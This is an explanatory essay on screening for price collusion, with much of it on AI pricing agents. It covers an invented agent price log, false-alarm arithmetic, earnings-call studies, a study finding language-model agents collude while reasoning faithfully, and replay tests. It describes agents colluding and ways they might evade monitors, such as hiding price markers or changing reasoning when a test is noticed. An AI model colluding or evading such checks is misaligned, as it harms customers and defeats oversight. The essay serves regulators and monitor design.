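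High prices don't prove coordination either. A paper on cartel screening from Konkurransetilsynet (2023), Norway's competition authority, gives the example of prices rising after some firms leave a market. Prices may have risen because fewer firms are competing or because the remaining firms have formed a cartel.

### Which explanation fits better?

In *Pro-competitive rationale of public price announcements*, Duquesne and Brosse, economists at the consultancy Compass Lexecon, suggest comparing two explanations of the same announcements. In the collusive one, announcements help sellers settle on a price and notice when somebody undercuts it. In the other, buyers and sellers learn from the announcements that supply is about to become scarce. Prices can rise in both cases, so the economists look for other differences.

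If announcements are a barometer, sellers should make them more often when supply is tight. Customers should also welcome them, because early warning of a shortage lets them use their stocks or arrange imports. If announcements are collusive, the announced price should reliably predict what customers pay after discounts, since rivals otherwise learn little about what to charge. Duquesne and Brosse also expect sellers to have more reason to collude during a glut, when competition would push prices down.

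The question about customers is useful, but a guilty seller can pass the other tests. In Harrington and Ye's model, high list prices make buyers bargain less aggressively, even though each buyer negotiates its own price. The air-cargo cartel tied its surcharges to a fuel index, so its increases followed costs closely. A seller that wants to coordinate may well wait for costs to rise, because its rivals are then more likely to want a higher price too.

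A monitor can learn more by asking whether the innocent reason for a price increase also explains its withdrawal. If seller A raises its price because fuel is expensive, then takes the increase back while fuel is just as expensive, the cost of fuel explains the increase but not the withdrawal.

### Five measures and a short log

Pricing agents can leave a much fuller record than managers do. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) recommends that platforms keep timestamped logs of agents' messages, prices and memory changes. The invented log below covers two pairs of rivals. Agents A and B both sell lamps and kettles, and B earns most of its profit from kettles. Agents C and D both sell toasters. Every price starts at $10, and each agent normally sells about 100 of each of its products a day.

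| Time | Offer | Rival's response | What the first agent does next | Units sold at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.00 | A raises lamps to $13.07 | B stays at $10 | Withdraws after 2 minutes | 0 |
| 9.10 | B raises lamps to $11.07 | A stays at $10 | Withdraws after 2 minutes | 0 |
| 9.20 | A raises lamps to $12.57 | B stays at $10 | Withdraws after 1 minute | 0 |
| 9.30 | B raises lamps to $11.57 | A stays at $10 | Withdraws after 1 minute | 0 |
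| 9.40 | A cuts kettles to $8.07 | B stays at $10 | Withdraws after 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9.50 | A raises lamps to $12.07 | B matches after 1 minute | Keeps the price | 90 a day |
| Monday | C raises toasters to $11 | D stays at $10 | Withdraws after 8 hours | 20 |
| Tuesday | C raises toasters to $110 | D stays at $10 | Withdraws after 3 minutes | 0 |
| Wednesday | C raises toasters to $11 | D matches | Withdraws after a day | 95 |
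| Friday | C raises toasters to $10.50 | D stays at $10 | Keeps the price | 80 a day |

A monitor could calculate five measures from this log:

| Measure | Lamps (A and B) | Toasters (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises withdrawn before any sale | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Exposure time before a withdrawal | 1 to 2 minutes | 3 minutes to a day |
| Withdrawals after a refusal, and after a match | 4 of 4, and 0 of 1 | 2 of 3, and 1 of 1 |
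| Gap between the two sellers' successive offers | $2, then $1, then zero | D made no offers |
| Marker that links separate markets | Prices ending in 7 cents, on lamps and kettles | None |

The first two measures indicate whether customers could have caused the withdrawal. A normally sells only 0.14 lamps in two minutes, so it could not have learned from a lack of sales that customers disliked $13.07, and it must have withdrawn the price for some other reason. C waited eight hours on Monday, which was long enough to see that it was losing business. Expected sales are a better guide than minutes, since a seller may lose very little business in an hour at four in the morning.

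The third measure comes closest to the definition of a reversible proposal, but it can mislead if used alone. Honest sellers also withdraw more often when rivals refuse to follow, because they lose customers. The pattern is suspicious mainly when the seller withdraws before it could have lost any customers.

Five offers are also too few to rule out chance. If A and B had kept one of their five price rises at random, they would have kept the matched one a fifth of the time. If they had made 20 offers, kept the four that the other matched and withdrawn the 16 that it refused, the probability of keeping exactly those four by chance would be one in 4,845.

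Converging offers can also have an innocent cause. Two agents that receive the same news about costs may arrive at the same price, especially if they run the same model. Idowu and colleagues consider this the basic difficulty in monitoring AI agents, because shared training data can make independent agents look coordinated. But the same cost news would normally move both prices in the same direction. Here A came down from $13.07 while B went up from $11.07, as people do when they haggle.

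The 7-cent endings work like the airlines' footnote designators. They connect A's kettle discount to the lamp offers, and A withdrew the discount a minute after B matched its lamp price. A monitor should first check how common these endings are, because a formula that adds a fixed margin to cost could produce them everywhere. It should also look for markers in one part of the log and test them on another, since a program that searches thousands of possible patterns will always find a few that mean nothing.

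Agents might learn to evade these measures. An agent could easily hide a marker, because changing the last digits of a price costs nothing. To hide a short exposure time, it would have to stay alone at the higher price for longer and lose more sales. A monitor should therefore give more weight to exposure time than to markers.

### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 sequences of offers, of which 20 are coordinating. Its test catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 980. It raises 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only about one alarm in four is correct. It also misses four coordinating sequences. For half of the alarms to be correct, the test would have to flag only 1.6 percent of the non-coordinating sequences while still catching 80 percent of the coordinating ones.

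A second test with the same error rates would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would confirm about 13 of the 16 correct alarms and only two or three of the 49 false ones, so about five in six confirmed alarms would be right. But two tests that use the same log will often be wrong in the same cases, so the second test should use different evidence.

Judging pairs of agents over a longer period would also help. A pair that produces 100 coordinating sequences a week would set off about 80 alarms, while an honest pair would set off about five. Fast agents can easily make many attempts, but those attempts also give a monitor more evidence. However, some honest pairs may behave oddly all the time. If a supplier changes its prices every hour, for example, its customers' agents may set off the same false alarm all week.

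Nobody knows how close these invented error rates are to those of real screens. The OECD's *Data screening tools in competition investigations* (2022) explains that authorities often keep their screening secret so that cartels can't learn to evade it, which makes it hard to estimate how well the screening works.

### Screening what companies say in public

*Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry* (Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden, 2021) examines whether large American airlines used their quarterly earnings calls to coordinate cuts in seats. Executives on these calls often talked about "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in how many seats they offered.

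On a 2008 call, Alaska Airlines made something very close to a reversible proposal. It said that high fuel prices required every carrier in a market to cut capacity. It would make some cuts, see how competitors responded, and, if it lost ground, be "very capable of reversing those actions".

The researchers collected 520 transcripts from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016. Besides searching for the phrase "capacity discipline", they used software to flag 248 transcripts that used "capacity" together with "demand" or "GDP". All three researchers then read these and agreed that 105 were about capacity discipline. More than half of the flagged transcripts were therefore false positives, even though finding the topic is easier than recognising a coordinating proposal.

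They compared this talk with the number of seats each airline offered on each route over the following three months, focusing on "legacy" carriers such as American, Delta and United. The comparison accounts for differences between airlines, routes and airports.

| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Seats offered afterwards |
|---|---|
| Every legacy airline on a route with at least two | 2.0% fewer |
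| Only one of the legacy airlines on such a route | 1.7% more by that airline |
| All but one of the legacy airlines | No clear change |
| An airline with the route to itself | No reduction |

The last three rows are the strongest evidence. If executives were only telling investors about cuts they had already decided on, an airline should have made those cuts whether or not its rivals talked about them too. Fares were about 0.6 percent higher when the airlines had talked, though that result is less certain.

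Some doubt remains about whether the talk caused the cuts. Aryal and colleagues checked for hidden causes by adding the following month's talk to the calculation. It should have made no difference, but it had a small, statistically significant link with seats in the opposite direction. They consider this reassuring, though a result near zero would have been more so. The 2 percent is also an average over hundreds of thousands of observations, so it can't identify which routes the airlines coordinated on. The study still gives a monitor reason to read rivals' statements together, since one airline's calls alone would have revealed nothing.

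The European Commission has used a similar screen to decide whom to investigate. According to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*, the Commission searched hundreds of thousands of earnings-call transcripts for 500 two-word terms, 100 about strategic decisions and 400 about what competitors were doing or would do. Tyre makers stood out, so officials read their transcripts manually and found phrases such as "we want to send a signal". In January 2024 the Commission carried out unannounced inspections at Michelin and several other companies.

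Michelin challenged the inspection in court. According to the law firm Ashurst, Michelin argued that nothing showed other industries had fewer suspicious phrases. It also argued that its managers were answering analysts' questions and could hardly have planned those answers as signals.

In July 2025 the EU's General Court largely upheld the inspection, because a plausible suspicion was enough to justify it. It annulled the part about an earlier period, for which the Commission had relied on later calls. The court's approach suits a screen with many false alarms, because a screen whose alarms are correct one time in four may justify inspecting a company but would be a very poor basis for a fine.

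In *Public Communication and Collusion*, Duso, Harrington and colleagues propose using language software to screen public corporate statements more generally. A screen like this for AI agents could cover every public message, but it would miss proposals that consist only of prices.

### Is it enough to read an agent's reasoning?

Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they choose a price. A monitor could read it and look for a plan to coordinate, but this works only if the agent states its real reasons and the monitor understands them.

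In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in a simulated market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Two or three copies of the same model competed for 300 rounds. Lee and Park compared each agent's reasoning with its behaviour in two ways.

For the first comparison, another model listed every causal claim in the reasoning, such as that the rival's price affected the agent's own sales. Lee and Park then checked these claims against statistical links in the record, mainly by testing whether past values of one quantity helped to predict another. For the second comparison, which concerned intent, they classified the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They classified the price as competitive if it was below the rival's previous price, cooperative if it was above it and neutral if it was close to it.

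The table shows some of the results with two sellers. A collusion score of 100 percent means the sellers earned as much as a monopolist would, and zero means they earned the competitive profit.

| Model | Collusion score | Match between stated and observed causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and observed intent (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 0.94 | 0.23 |
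| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 18% | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Below zero | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of causes and still charged well above the competitive price. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close to the monopoly profit, and its stated intentions largely matched its prices. Across the nine models, collusion had no clear relationship with accuracy about causes, although nine models are too few to detect any but a very strong relationship. With three sellers, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still earned more than the competitive profit, though less than with two sellers.

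Faithful reasoning and collusive pricing can therefore occur together. For example, an agent may keep its price high to avoid a price war and state that reason honestly, even though the high price harms customers. A monitor that looks only for dishonest or inconsistent reasoning would not flag this agent.

The paper's subtitle goes too far in saying that monitoring an agent's reasoning "cannot detect" collusion, since Lee and Park also write that a regulator could have recognised the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning. Their measures are also fairly coarse. Two agents that both stay at the monopoly price count as neutral, because each is matching the other's last price. The score for causes uses only four quantities, so a model can do well by saying that they all affect each other. These weaknesses cast some doubt on how the models rank, but GPT-5 reasoned accurately and set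 high prices, which is enough to show that good reasoning doesn't clear an agent of collusion.

Reversible proposals are also hard to interpret. An agent might write, "Raise the price to $12 and go back if B does not follow," because it wants to coordinate or only because it fears losing customers to B. The sentence is a good reason to investigate, but the monitor still needs to find out what the agent is responding to.

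### Replaying the agent with a different answer

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that investigators can reset an AI agent and change what it sees. This lets them test what would have happened if a rival had matched a price, which they can't do with a human manager.

As in the experiment proposed earlier, a monitor could restore agent A to the moment just after it raised its lamp price to $12.57, run it 20 times with B refusing and 20 times with B matching, and count how often A withdraws the increase in each case.

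The monitor also has to separate B's response from the response of customers. In a real log the two usually go together, because a seller whose rival refuses to follow soon loses sales. In a replay, the monitor can change one and leave the other alone:

| What the agent sees in the replay | An agent waiting for its rival | An agent testing demand |
|---|---|---|
| The rival refuses, but sales hold up | Withdraws | Keeps the higher price |
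| The rival matches, but sales fall | Keeps the higher price | Withdraws |

Real agents will probably respond somewhat to both, so the monitor should compare how often they withdraw in each case. It could test a suspected marker in the same way, by replaying the log with B's prices ending in 3 cents instead of 7. If A stops responding to B's offers, the digits were part of the message. Idowu and colleagues similarly suggest replaying episodes with the agents' communication altered or partly removed, to see whether they still coordinate.

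To replay a decision accurately, the monitor needs a saved record of the model version, its instructions, its memory and everything it had seen. Outside regulators would need the owner or the platform to provide these. Lee and Park add that such tests take a lot of computing, and that an agent may change its reasoning if it notices the test. A capable agent might well find it odd if its sales held up in a replay although the rival was $2 cheaper. Small changes to real records would be harder to notice, and random audits would make it harder for agents to behave well only when they expect a check.

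An owner could also run replays before deploying an agent. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues for requiring certification before AI agents make market decisions. Replays could be part of that certification, though the owner would have to repeat them whenever the model or its instructions changed.

Lee and Park also suggest auditing the prices themselves, for instance by checking whether they stay above the competitive level for a long time. This can catch coordination that leaves no trace in messages or reasoning. But it requires data on the whole market, and it may not show which agent was responsible.

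### Rules that make proposals rarer or clearer

A marketplace for agents could also change its rules so that it has fewer suspicious offers to examine. Idowu and colleagues match measures against human collusion with possible equivalents for AI. For market design, they suggest, for example, having agents submit prices without seeing one another's current choices and giving them only delayed or averaged information about rivals.

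Sealed prices would stop A and B from bargaining before a price takes effect, but each could still respond in the next round. Delayed information would make a proposal slower and more expensive, but delays are hard to arrange in a shop because customers need to see current prices, and a rival's agent can look at the same page. Both rules suit auctions better because the organiser controls what bidders see.

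Three other rules would directly restrict the option to withdraw. A binding offer achieves little if the seller can announce a new price a minute later, so it also needs a minimum duration. A five-day minimum would deter the two sellers at $10 from any attempt whose chance of success is below the 19 percent worked out earlier.

A fee for withdrawal could have the same effect without keeping the price high. If success is worth $4,200 to A and exposure costs nothing, a fee of *F* makes an attempt worthwhile only when its chance of success is above

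*F* / (4,200 + *F*).

A $100 fee would therefore deter only attempts with less than a 2.3 percent chance of success. The fee would have to be nearly $1,000 to deter A as much as five days of exposure would.

All these rules also affect honest sellers. With a minimum duration, customers would keep paying a higher price that the seller already regretted. With a fee, C would pay for its typing error, and some sellers would keep an unnecessary increase to avoid the charge. A marketplace could allow each owner a few free withdrawals a month, which would cover most mistakes but not hundreds of attempts. The allowance should belong to the owner rather than to each agent because, as Idowu and colleagues point out, people can copy or slightly modify an agent at almost no cost and present it as a new one.

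Another option is to let agents cut prices at any time but raise them only once a day, as Austrian petrol stations do. Customers would still benefit when an agent quickly withdrew a price rise. An agent whose attempts to coordinate a rise succeed 2 percent of the time would need 50 days on average to succeed, instead of perhaps an afternoon.

A rule that makes proposals rarer may make the remaining ones more convincing, because the seller has given something up to make them. A small fee could therefore help sellers who are serious about coordinating, so the fee or the minimum duration has to be large enough to deter those sellers too.

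Regulators have tried versions of binding offers, minimum durations and withdrawal fees in human markets, without clear evidence of success. Researchers have apparently not tested any of the three on AI agents, but they have simulated some other restrictions:

| Rule | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Less information about past prices | In a simulation with language-model agents, prices were 7% above the competitive level instead of 22% |
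| Penalty for charging more than the market average | In a simulation with Q-learning programs, collusion fell close to zero as the penalty grew |
| Instruction not to collude | In a simulation with language-model agents, prices fell almost to cost |

In the study by Chica and colleagues that Idowu and colleagues describe, the penalty applied whenever a program charged more than the market average, so it fell on whichever seller raised its price first. That makes it close to a tax on proposals. In a real market, it would also fall on sellers that charged more because their products were better or their costs were higher.

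Keppo and colleagues found that the instruction not to collude brought prices down to between 1.03 and 1.05, when each unit cost 1 to supply. That is below the competitive price, so the sellers gave up profits they could have earned without colluding. An owner would have little reason to give its agent such an instruction voluntarily, and a marketplace that required one would need a way to check that the owner had not added another that cancelled it.
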